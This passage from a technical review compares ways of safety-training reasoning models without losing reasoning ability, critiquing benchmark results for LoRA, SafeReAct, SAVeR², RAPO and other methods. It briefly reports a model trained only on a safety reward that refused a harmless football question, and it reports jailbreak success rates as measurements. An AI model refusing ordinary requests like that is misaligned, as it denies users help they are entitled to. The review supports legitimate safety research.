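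The experiments that found no effect of authorship on reasoning used LoRA or a low learning rate. Xie and colleagues, who found a large effect, updated all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00005. The simplest explanation is that unfamiliar text does serious damage mainly when training is strong enough for the model to absorb it. The exception is the swap between Qwen3-1.7B and the DeepSeek model, which caused a loss of 22.6 points with LoRA at a low learning rate.

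Two later papers agree that distribution shift matters but explain its source differently. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that even data the model wrote itself stop matching its output during training, because the examples stay fixed while the model changes. In their method, the model keeps writing new responses, and a frozen copy of it, instructed to refuse, supplies the target probabilities for each token. In a comparison with ThinkSafe and SafeChain that used prompts from the same dataset and updated all the weights, they report that their method balanced safety and reasoning better, with the largest gains on small models. They also found that the frozen copy's probabilities differ most from the model's in the first ten tokens of a response, which determine whether the model complies, while SFT gives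 every token equal weight.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EOPSA* that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of that disagreement. Of those tokens, 71% had nothing to do with safety and reflected punctuation, common words or changes of phrasing. Liu and colleagues therefore trained only on the tokens that bear on refusal, about 2% of the total, and report that this made models safer and better at reasoning than training on every token did. This fits the idea that changes of style cause some of the loss. However, their method also shortens the responses used in training, so the selection of tokens may not explain all of the improvement.

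DGR remains the strongest evidence that the wording of the examples can cause a large loss, since accuracy rose by 30 points with the same model and settings. It is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity is the reason. A model soon learns to predict a sentence it sees 1,000 times, so the trace in DirectRefusal can't stay unfamiliar for long. The model may instead learn to end every trace after one line. Varied refusals might weaken that habit no matter who wrote them.

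Two further training sets could distinguish between these explanations. For the first, another model would paraphrase the DirectRefusal examples in 1,000 different ways, at the same length as the DGR versions. For the second, the target model would write one refusal trace, and every example would repeat it. The second set should do less damage if unfamiliar text causes the loss, and the first should do less damage if repetition causes it.

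## Experiments that limit which weights change

One way to reduce the safety tax is to use better examples. Another is to keep the same examples but restrict how training can change the model's weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's billions of weights, but a small change may be enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. If so, most of the change does nothing for safety, and some of it may disrupt weights the model needs for reasoning.

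Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, took this idea from research on chat models. Earlier studies had traced refusal to one or a few directions in a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. To see how broad a change full fine-tuning makes, Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared the weights of the distilled 14B model before and after safety training. They calculated the stable rank of each matrix of differences, $\Delta W$:

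$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the change in one independent direction, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. The stable rank is 1 when all the strength is in one direction and 50 when it is spread evenly over 50 directions. Most layers had a stable rank between about 40 and 100, so their changes were much broader than a single direction but still narrow compared with the maximum, which is 5,120 for most matrices in this model.

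### LoRA with direct refusals

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the distilled 7B and 14B Qwen models on DirectRefusal, the dataset behind the 31-point loss, and added the distilled 8B Llama model in a January 2026 revision. They compared five passes of full fine-tuning with ten passes of LoRA, both at Huang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00005. By default, their LoRA had rank 4 and changed only the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. It did not change the attention blocks, which move information between tokens.

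After every pass, the researchers tested the models on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and MBPP. The models answered each question eight times at a temperature of 0.6, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer, so these scores are more reliable than most scores in the first studies.

Full fine-tuning made the models safe but much less accurate. With LoRA, the best versions of the 7B model matched or slightly beat the original on AIME and the coding tests, and scored slightly lower on GPQA. Their safety rate on StrongREJECT was about 3 points below the fully fine-tuned model's. The 14B model became about as safe with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, but still lost a little accuracy, mainly on AIME and the coding tests. The 8B model also lost some accuracy on AIME. Xue and Mirzasoleiman published these results as plots without exact scores, so the size of the remaining losses is uncertain.

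Comparing the original model with the best of ten checkpoints also makes LoRA look slightly better than it is. Based on the variation Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, the 7B model's AIME score would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points even with eight attempts per problem. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would then score about 3.4 points above their average by luck. This is too small to explain the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but it could hide a modest loss in reasoning from LoRA.

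Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found a fault in the usual software for the coding tests. It begins the model's response with a sentence that introduces a Python script, which makes a reasoning model skip its trace and start writing code. They suspect this is why *SafeChain* measured such a low HumanEval score for the untrained 7B model. The same sentence helps a fully fine-tuned model, which often refuses to answer without it. Part of the loss from DirectRefusal therefore occurs because the model refuses programming problems it might have been able to solve.

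### Rank, modules and layers

If refusal needs only a small change, a very low rank should be enough. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the 14B model at ranks 1, 4, 8 and 64. Accuracy barely changed between ranks 1 and 8 but was lower at rank 64 and lower still with full fine-tuning. Safety also fell noticeably between ranks 4 and 64, though full fine-tuning gave a safer model than rank 64. They recommend a very low rank, and conclude in the revision that rank 1 is enough.

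They suggest that the intermediate ranks are harder to train, but the LoRA settings may also have contributed. Their version computes the new weights as

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ a constant, which they set to 16. The multiplier $\alpha/r$ falls from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64, so the model may have learned to refuse more slowly at the higher rank. Slow learning can't be the full explanation, because it should have preserved reasoning better, and accuracy fell instead.

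Training the attention blocks as well as the MLP blocks made no clear difference. Within an MLP block, the up projection is one of two matrices that expand a token's representation into a longer list of numbers, and the down projection compresses the result. Updating only the up projection gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, better than updating the whole block, while updating only the down projection did noticeably worse.

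The choice of layers mattered too. The 14B model has 48 layers, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained rank-1 updates to the up projections in 16 of them at a time. Training layers 17 to 32 gave the best results. Its scores on AIME and GPQA were about as good as those from training all 48 layers, and its scores on the coding tests were slightly worse. Training layers 5 to 20 or layers 25 to 40 gave noticeably worse results. This agrees with earlier work on chat models, which found the refusal direction most clearly in the middle layers.

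A rank-1 update to 16 up projections contains about 300,000 trainable numbers, or 0.002% of the model's weights. The success of such a small update is strong evidence that a model needs only a small change to refuse plain harmful requests. It is less certain that up projections and middle layers are the best places to make that change, because the evidence comes only from a Qwen architecture.

Attention may still contribute to the original failure to refuse. Yin and colleagues found that the intention to refuse drops sharply at the end of the trace, and they suspect that certain attention heads weaken it there. The two findings are compatible, since an MLP update in the middle layers could make the refusal signal strong enough to persist despite those heads.

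### Possible reasons for LoRA's advantage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that a low-rank update interferes less with the weights used for reasoning, and they prove a version of this for a simplified linear model. As a more direct test, they measured how far each update overlaps with the original weights. One of their four measures is

$$\frac{\lVert W^\top \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert},$$

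which is zero when the update writes to directions that the original matrix doesn't use. LoRA's updates overlapped less than those from full fine-tuning in most parts of the model, but often only slightly.

They then tried to reduce the overlap further. Adding a penalty for overlap during training gave no consistent benefit, whatever its strength. They also edited the finished LoRA update, removing everything that lay along the 64 strongest directions of the original matrix. This made the model less safe, so they enlarged the remaining update by up to 25% to compensate. The edited model did slightly better than ordinary LoRA on AIME, GPQA and MBPP and slightly worse on HumanEval. If overlap caused most of the remaining loss, removing it should have helped more. But the measure of overlap may be too crude, since the original weights store grammar and facts as well as reasoning.

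The learning rate is another possible explanation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 0.00005 throughout, which is high for full fine-tuning. In the earlier study by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, the 7B model kept its reasoning best at a tenth of that rate. The STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models lost only about a point on average even though training changed all their weights, so it is possible to avoid a large loss without restricting which weights change. The restriction may mainly prevent the damage that a high learning rate would otherwise do, which is still useful to a developer who can't try many settings.

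### LoRA runs with different results

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a form of LoRA, using rank 16, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 15 passes. Training on the original refusals left the average safety rate at 38.3%, while average accuracy went from 57.8% to 58.0%. Training with the same settings on refusals that the model had rewritten in its own words gave a safety rate of 98.7% and an accuracy of 59.2%.

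This seems to show that LoRA can't teach a model refusals in unfamiliar wording, but the scores are odd. Five of the eight test scores for the model trained on the original refusals match the untrained model's to one decimal place, including its score on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. Compressing the weights, as QLoRA does, would normally change at least a few answers. The run may have failed, or some of the figures may belong to the untrained model. The learning rate was a fifth of the one Xue and Mirzasoleiman used, which could also have left the model undertrained, though that would not explain why the rewritten refusals worked so well.

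The run with rewritten refusals is more informative because full fine-tuning on the same data had still lowered this model's accuracy by 9 points, and QLoRA removed that loss. Combining familiar wording with a restricted update may therefore work better than familiar wording alone, although the learning rate and the number of passes also changed.

Other teams have measured large losses with LoRA. In and colleagues, who also used QLoRA, saw the distilled 7B model lose 17 points after training on refusals without a harm check. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found almost no loss with the same model and similar data. In and colleagues limited AIME answers to 8,000 tokens, which may explain some of the difference. Lee and colleagues trained seven models with LoRA and measured an average loss of only 1.5 points with either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. But Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points when it was trained on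 another model's safety data, so a low rank evidently doesn't prevent large losses with every kind of text.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues used LoRA to train models on o1-mini's responses to harmful prompts in ten languages, then repeated the training on only the simple refusals. Accuracy on GSM8K still fell by 4.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 5.2 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 8.9 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They used rank 16, a learning rate four times Xue and Mirzasoleiman's and many thousands of examples. This suggests that a low rank limits the damage only when training is fairly short and uses a fairly low learning rate.

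### SafeReAct

Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that reasoning training hides a model's safety behaviour without removing it, so a small update during safety training could be enough to bring it back.

The first three interventions changed only the prompt, for example by adding a reminder to behave responsibly or examples of refusals. They reduced harmful answers from the distilled 7B and 8B models, but also cut accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 13 points. No weights changed, so weight damage can't explain this loss. Directing a model's reasoning towards safety may itself make the model worse at maths, and restricting the weight update would not prevent that.

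Next, Li and colleagues removed weights that matter for reasoning but not for safety. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the inputs it receives. They then deleted the weights that scored in the top 40% on the s1 reasoning problems but not in the top 30% on safety examples. Both models then gave far fewer harmful answers. Deleting a random 20% of the weights did not have this effect.

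This supports the idea that reasoning training hides safety behaviour, but a model without its most active reasoning weights may also be too damaged to write useful harmful instructions. Random deletion only partly controls for that damage, because many of the weights it removes matter little. Li and colleagues also say the distilled DeepSeek models were not built on safety-aligned models, so it is less clear what behaviour reasoning training could have hidden. The refusals may come from pretraining or from training on DeepSeek-R1's responses.

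*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss of safety appears only when the chain of thought is switched on. This also fits the idea of hidden safety behaviour, but it fits less well with the Qwen3 results of Latif and colleagues, where switching off the chain of thought reduced unsafe answers by at most 9 points.

Li and colleagues turned the pruning experiment into a training method, SafeReAct:

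1. They delete the reasoning weights from a copy of the model, then give the copy harmful prompts followed by a reminder not to generate harmful content.
2. They train LoRA updates so that the full model's activations on the same harmful prompts, without the reminder, move towards the copy's.
3. They also train the model to keep its original activations on LIMO's reasoning examples.

The training signal comes from activations at every fifth layer, and the harmful prompts need no written refusals. The training loss combines the two goals:

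$$\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total, here 300. The first term measures the distance from the pruned copy on harmful prompts, and the second measures the distance from the original model on reasoning examples. Training starts with all the weight on safety and ends with equal weight on each.

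They compared SafeReAct with two other methods. The first was Circuit Breaker, an existing method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful content, with the same LoRA settings and layers as SafeReAct. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on SafeChain plus the s1 reasoning examples, with rank-16 LoRA throughout the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and MATH-500, then the percentage of harmful answers on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. OpenThinker-7B is another reasoning model built from a Qwen chat model.

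| Model | Before training | Circuit Breaker | SafeChain with s1 examples | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B | 92, 83; harmful 45 | 92, 82; harmful 47 | 71, 70; harmful 8 | 91, 81; harmful 1 |
| Distilled 8B | 88, 81; harmful 33 | 85, 79; harmful 2 | 63, 66; harmful 27 | 87, 80; harmful 0 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 93, 78; harmful 43 | 85, 73; harmful 41 | 79, 69; harmful 9 | 91, 76; harmful 0 |
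| Distilled 14B | 94, 85; harmful 23 | 86, 82; harmful 17 | 81, 75; harmful 7 | 94, 84; harmful 0 |

SafeReAct lowered scores by at most 2 points on either test and almost eliminated harmful answers. Circuit Breaker lowered the GSM8K scores of OpenThinker and the 14B model by 8 points and made them hardly any safer. Since both methods changed the same parts of the model at the same rank, the difference must come from what they trained the model to do.

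Training on SafeChain with LoRA lowered scores by 9 to 25 points, or 15 on average, though Li and colleagues put the loss at about 20% in their text. This is the clearest evidence against LoRA as a complete remedy, because the loss occurred even though the training data included worked reasoning problems. Lee and colleagues, however, found an average loss of only 1.5 points with the same combination. The scoring may have exaggerated the loss that Li and colleagues found. Their distilled 7B model started at only 83% on MATH-500, compared with 94.1% in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. A short token limit could explain both the low starting score and part of the loss.

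SafeReAct's own drop in accuracy is also less certain than it looks in the table. Li and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$, and the 7B model's GSM8K score ranged from 86% to 91%, with the best result at the value they chose. But $\alpha$ multiplies both parts of the training loss, and their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels a constant factor. The five-point range may therefore be mostly variation between training runs. If so, another run of SafeReAct could easily lower the score by 5 or 6 points instead of 1.

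### Freezing the weights that matter for reasoning

LoRA limits the rank of an update but not which parts of a matrix it changes. Reasoning-preserved safety alignment (RPSA), a method that Chen, Li, He and Feng proposed in 2025, instead protects particular weights. As Xie and colleagues describe it, RPSA finds the weights that are critical for reasoning and freezes them during safety training. It identifies them with the diagonal of the Fisher information, which for a weight $\theta_i$ is

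$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

A large Fisher value $F_i$ means that a slight change to that weight would noticeably change the probability of the text $y$. For small changes $\Delta\theta_i$, the model's distribution over responses shifts by roughly $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(\Delta\theta_i)^2$. If one weight has a Fisher value of 100 and another has a value of 1, then by this estimate, changing the first shifts the distribution 100 times as much as changing the second by the same amount. Freezing the first therefore gives more protection.

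The estimate treats each weight separately, so it misses cases where two changes are harmless alone but damaging together. It also becomes less accurate as the weights move further. A more basic problem is that reasoning and refusal may share weights. Yan and colleagues found the two entangled in the neurons most important for safety, so freezing those neurons could protect reasoning but make refusals harder to restore. Xie and colleagues did not test RPSA against their own method, so their paper doesn't show how serious this problem is.

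*SAVeR²* takes a related approach, removing from each update the part of the safety change that would directly lower the reasoning reward. This prevents a loss of reasoning reward only to a first approximation, and if safety and reasoning conflict strongly, little of the safety change may be left.

### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Most of the evidence for small updates comes from tests on plain harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested safety on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails and treated jailbreaks as out of scope. Li and colleagues also used plain requests, taken from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. They had already used JailbreakBench to decide how many weights to prune and AdvBench to choose which weights to spare, so the near-zero harmful rates on both are weaker evidence than results on fresh prompts would be.

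Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence that a low-rank update can protect against disguised requests. Training s1.1-7B on rewritten refusals with QLoRA raised its safety rate on WildJailbreak from 48.8% to 97.2%, while full fine-tuning on the same refusals raised it to 91.2%. With 250 test prompts, that difference is probably real, though the QLoRA run made three times as many passes through the data.

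Results in other languages were much worse. After LoRA training on o1-mini's responses, the Gemma model's rate of successful jailbreaks on Zhang, Liu and colleagues' multilingual test rose from 5.0% to 21.6%. Full fine-tuning gave a similar rate, 19.8%, so the low rank wasn't the cause. Changing the training data made more difference. Training on only the simple refusals gave Gemma a rate of 12.0% and lowered the Llama model's rate from 12.5% to 5.9%.

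The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more for robustness than the number of weights that training can change. Limiting the update works best when the model can already recognise a harmful request and only has to learn to refuse it, as is usually the case with plain requests. Many jailbreaks make a harmful request look harmless, and a rank-1 update may be too small to teach a model to recognise unfamiliar disguises. Testing Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-1 and fully fine-tuned models on the same jailbreaks would show whether the smaller update protects less against them.

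## Reinforcement learning for safety

Most of the safety methods so far train a model to reproduce written examples. RL instead rewards the model for safe responses it writes itself. There are two reasons to expect this to damage reasoning less.

RL trains the model on text it generated itself, which avoids most of the distribution shift that SFT can cause. If a model refuses a harmful request in 4 of 16 attempts, GRPO makes those four refusals more likely, including their wording. If the model never refuses, there are no refusals to reinforce, so many teams begin with a short round of SFT, called a warm-up.

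The same RL run can also reward correct maths and code. If a change makes the model reason worse, the model gets less reward on those problems, and later updates counteract the change.

Training a model on its own text is not enough to protect its reasoning. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) developed an RL method called TARS in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. In early runs, they used only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The reward soon levelled off and the responses became much shorter. The model settled on the shortest kind of reasoning trace in its warm-up data, and refused a harmless request to explain how to shoot a goal in football. When the warm-up data included some empty traces, the model stopped writing traces altogether. Refusing takes little reasoning, so a safety reward alone does not encourage the model to keep reasoning. Adding harmless requests, with a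 separate reward for helpful answers, made the traces longer again.

### SFT and RL on the same prompts

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They trained the distilled 8B Llama and 14B Qwen models on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that resemble them, and 3,000 maths problems from GSM8K and MATH. They used SFT on one copy of each model and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on another. The table also includes RECAP, their own RL method, and two existing SFT datasets without maths problems. All figures are percentages, and "safety" is the safety rate on StrongREJECT.

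| Training | 8B safety | 8B MATH-500 | 8B GSM8K | 8B AIME | 14B safety | 14B MATH-500 | 14B GSM8K | 14B AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 81.0 | 90.3 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 86.4 | 95.2 | 86.7 |
| STAR-1 | 77.0 | 81.8 | 90.7 | 66.7 | 82.7 | 87.2 | 95.9 | 86.7 |
| SafeChain | 68.1 | 79.4 | 91.3 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 89.6 | 96.4 | 86.7 |
| SFT, same prompts | 73.5 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 63.3 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.9 | 83.3 |
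| DAPO, same prompts | 96.8 | 82.2 | 93.7 | 66.7 | 99.0 | 88.8 | 97.2 | 86.7 |
| RECAP, same prompts | 99.7 | 83.6 | 93.7 | 70.0 | 99.0 | 90.0 | 97.8 | 86.7 |

RL made the models much safer than SFT did, but the difference in reasoning was small. DAPO beat SFT by 2.4 and 1.3 points on GSM8K and by one AIME problem at each size, and the MATH-500 results were mixed. SFT had done little damage to reasoning, so RL had little room to do better. Even after training on STAR-1, which contains no maths, the 8B model solved only one fewer AIME problem and the 14B model solved as many as before.

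These tests could also miss a decline in reasoning. An AIME problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right, so a model could become much less reliable and keep the same score. The other two tests resemble the maths problems in the training data. Training also cut responses off at 8,000 tokens, which taught the models to finish within that limit. If the tests had a similar limit, some of the gain would come from finishing more answers.

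Kim and colleagues also compared SFT and RL, starting from the same warmed-up model and using the same prompts and similar compute. On GPQA, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, the RL model scored higher than the SFT model and about as well as the original model. But the learning rate was 0.0003 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, a 300-fold difference that could explain the result by itself. They also started from an ordinary 1.5B Qwen chat model, which had no reasoning training for safety training to undo.

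### Recovery from a bad start

RECAP addresses a weakness that Peng and colleagues found in reasoning models, which tend to continue in whatever direction a trace begins. When they made the distilled 32B model continue from the first 200 words of traces by the much less safe 1.5B model, the 32B model's safety rate on StrongREJECT fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. Weak openings also lowered its MATH-500 score from 89.8% to 82.8%. With openings from the 32B model, the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score rose from 77.8% to 91.2%.

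RECAP therefore starts some of the model's reasoning with a flawed opening during training. Half of the harmful prompts come with up to 500 words of unsafe reasoning, and half of the harmless prompts that look harmful come with overcautious reasoning. Maths problems have no such opening. The model continues from the opening and is rewarded only for its final answer, so it has to depart from the flawed reasoning to get the reward. The training update skips the tokens in the opening, so the model doesn't learn to imitate them.

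Over three random seeds, the 8B model's average MATH-500 score was 81.1% before training, 83.1% after DAPO and 84.3% after RECAP. Its AIME scores were 71.1%, 64.5% and 72.2% respectively. The 14B model's AIME score rose by about one point with both methods. Peng and colleagues don't claim to know why RECAP did slightly better in maths. Because both methods used the same maths problems, the comparison is good evidence that the bad openings did no harm. It can't show how the safety training itself affected the scores, because neither method was tested without it.

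Peng and colleagues ran RL on the 2,000 safety and look-alike prompts, without any maths, to choose the length and number of the openings. Maths scores from those runs would have been better evidence of whether safety training harms reasoning, but they report only safety and over-refusal results.

### SAVeR² step by step

Sun and colleagues designed SAVeR² specifically to remove the safety tax. They applied it to distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. It has five parts:

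1. **Warm-up.** A stronger model responds to 100 harmful prompts from STAR-1. Each trace assesses the request and identifies the harmful intent, and the answer refuses and suggests safe alternatives. The target model trains on these responses once.
2. **Choice of prompts.** The warmed-up model answers each candidate prompt several times. Its average reward $R$ gives the prompt a difficulty of $d = 1 - R$, and the method favours prompts of medium difficulty.
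3. **Safety rewards.** GPT-4o scores four things: whether the trace assesses the risk, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the trace and answer agree, and whether the answer gives useful, safe advice. All four count equally.
4. **Mixed batches.** Training combines harmful prompts with reasoning problems. Programs check the maths answers and run the code, and a model grades answers in other subjects.
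5. **Gradient correction.** When the safety update would lower the reasoning reward, the method removes the part that conflicts.

Medium difficulty matters because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when every response earns the same reward. After discarding the easiest tenth of the prompts, Sun and colleagues sampled the rest with weights proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(d-d^*)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

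where $d^*$ is the mean difficulty and $s$ the standard deviation. If these are 0.5 and 0.2, a prompt with a difficulty of 0.9 has about 14% of the weight of one at 0.5. The final sets had 1,000 to 3,000 prompts for the distilled models and 15,000 for R1. With randomly chosen prompts, the reward never settled.

For the gradient correction, let $g_s$ be the change to the weights that most improves safety, and $g_r$ the one that most improves reasoning. If their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative, they conflict, and the method replaces $g_s$ with

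$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_s = (-3, 4)$ and $g_r = (1, 0)$. The safety update would move the first weight in the wrong direction for reasoning. The correction sets that component to zero and leaves the second unchanged, which gives $(0, 4)$.

Before this step, SAVeR² drops the reasoning problems that conflict most with the safety update, so that the correction removes less of the update. But these are the problems that the update is most likely to make harder for the model, and dropping them means that the correction protects them least.

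The paper is also inconsistent about the final update. Its text adds the reasoning gradient to the corrected safety gradient, but its pseudocode uses only the safety gradient. In the pseudocode version, the reasoning problems limit the safety update without training the model to solve them.

### SAVeR²'s reasoning scores

All figures are percentages. MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

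| Test | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 79.8 | 77.8 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.3 | 13.9 | 39.8 | 33.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 72.0 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| MMLU | 41.4 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 67.7 | 64.6 |
| Average | 45.9 | 47.4 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
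| StrongREJECT (safety) | 32.9 | 99.4 | 52.1 | 99.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 |

After training, the models refused nearly every plain harmful request, and their average reasoning scores changed by less than 1.5 points. The training also appears to have been well targeted, since the trained model's next-token probabilities differed from the original model's throughout responses to harmful prompts but stayed close to them on general prompts.

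The scores don't support Sun and colleagues' further claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The 7B model solved 10 fewer of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems, a drop of 6.0 points. The averages at 1.5B and 14B rose mainly because of small tests, with one more AIME problem solved at each size and a few more correct programs on HumanEval. On MMLU, the largest test, the 14B model lost 3.1 points and R1's score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. If Sun and colleagues used all of the roughly 14,000 MMLU questions, chance is unlikely to explain either drop. The comparison for R1 includes no maths or coding test.

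Their own definition of the tax counts only losses. Averaged across the tests, the tax is 0.7 points at 1.5B, 1.2 at 7B and 0.8 at 14B. Random variation inflates these figures, because chance gains on some tests can't offset chance losses on others. Scores on three further tests also fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points. A small, uneven loss probably remains.

The reasoning scores also seem to come from a version trained without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because the safety scores match that version's. The reasoning scores may therefore not apply to the version that Sun and colleagues trained to refuse fewer harmless requests.

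#### Without mixed data or the gradient correction

Sun and colleagues retrained the 7B model several times, leaving out one part of the method each time. In this table, the StrongREJECT safety rate is an average over plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak.

| Version | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.8 | 39.8 | 50.2 | 53.2 |
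| Full method | 93.1 | 33.7 | 99.6 | 98.4 |
| No reasoning problems | 90.6 | 30.1 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| No gradient correction | 90.6 | 32.5 | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| No reward for assessing risk | 92.2 | 34.9 | 93.7 | 89.6 |
| No reward for harmless content | 90.6 | 34.3 | 78.2 | 66.4 |
| No reward for consistency | 91.8 | 30.1 | 92.8 | 93.2 |

Compared with the full method, leaving out the reasoning problems lowered the MATH-500 score by 2.5 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 3.6, while leaving out the gradient correction lowered them by 2.5 and 1.2. These drops are in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence for either safeguard because differences of this size may be ordinary variation between training runs. Removing the reward for harmless content also lowered MATH-500 by 2.5 points, and removing the reward for consistency also lowered LiveCodeBench by 3.6, although neither reward has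 any obvious connection with maths or programming.

The table is more informative about the coding loss. All six trained versions scored 5 to 10 points below the original on LiveCodeBench, so one unlucky training run can't explain the drop. An unusually lucky score for the original model could explain it, since all six are compared with that score. Some of the loss may come from the warm-up, because a separate row labelled "SFT", probably the model after the warm-up alone, already has a LiveCodeBench score of 34.9%.

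### RL without rewards for correct answers

Any harm that safety training does to reasoning is easier to see when the method doesn't also reward correct reasoning. RAPO, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed to resist complex jailbreaks, nearly meets this condition. During a warm-up, the model learns to begin each trace with a paragraph about safety, using examples that the original model wrote. RL then uses two rewards. The first is highest when the paragraph's depth suits the complexity of the request, and the second depends on whether the model refuses a harmful request or addresses a harmless one. Neither closely checks whether a helpful answer is correct, so gains in reasoning skill are unlikely to hide a loss caused by the safety training.

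Wei and colleagues compared RAPO with other methods on the same mix of prompts. Intent-Aware is an SFT method that teaches a model to work out what the user wants before it answers. The GRPO model was trained with only RAPO's second reward. The first three columns give accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and the last three give the share of WildJailbreak prompts that got a harmful response.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Distilled 1.5B | Harmful, 8B | Harmful, 1.7B | Harmful, 1.5B |
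|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 41.9 | 31.2 | 62.3 | 70.9 | 68.7 |
| Intent-Aware (SFT) | 62.8 | 41.5 | 29.8 | 56.1 | 22.3 | 40.2 |
| GRPO | 61.6 | 41.6 | 30.6 | 38.5 | 31.4 | 42.5 |
| TARS | 60.9 | 41.6 | 30.1 | 35.3 | 26.7 | 44.6 |
| RAPO | 60.3 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 5.6 |

RAPO made all three models much harder to jailbreak and lowered their scores by 2.7, 0.8 and 0.9 points. The test has 12,000 questions, so the 8B model's loss is too large to be chance. The average loss over the three models was 1.5 points with RAPO, 0.8 with GRPO and 0.7 with Intent-Aware SFT. After GRPO and SFT, the models gave harmful responses to an average of 37% and 40% of the prompts, respectively. At similar levels of safety, RL without maths rewards therefore had no visible advantage over SFT, though a maths or coding test might still have shown a difference.

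The warm-up could account for most of the reasoning ability lost under RAPO. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 41.9% to 40.9% after the warm-up and was 41.1% after RL. The score fell to 40.2% when Wei and colleagues used only harmful prompts. The difference is small, but it agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless requests help protect reasoning.

RL methods can also differ greatly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use no safety examples in *AlphaAlign*. They prompt the model to assess the safety of each request before answering. They reward it for refusing harmful requests and penalise it for refusing harmless ones, using stock phrases to recognise refusals. A second model scores the helpfulness of answers to harmless requests, and only answers that score above average receive an extra reward. Training takes fewer than 200 steps. They report that AlphaAlign maintains or improves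 mathematical reasoning.

Sun and colleagues found otherwise when they applied it to the distilled models, which solved four fewer AIME problems at 1.5B and three fewer at both 7B and 14B. The table gives the change in their five-test average, in percentage points. In the PPO and GRPO rows, the only reward was for a safe response. PPO is an older RL algorithm that AlphaAlign also uses.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | Mean |
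|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| GRPO | −1.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| PPO | −1.9 | −3.4 | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| STAR-1 (SFT) | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| AlphaAlign | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.0 | −5.5 |

Four of the five RL methods lost less on average than STAR-1, but AlphaAlign lost more. Its biggest drop was on MMLU at 14B, from 67.7% to 51.1%. Formatting may explain part of this drop, because AlphaAlign trains the model to put its answer between special tags, which a grader might not handle. Even so, TARS did much better than AlphaAlign without any reward for correct maths or code, so the design of the rewards and the warm-up seems to matter at least as much as the choice of RL.

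### Gains that can hide a loss

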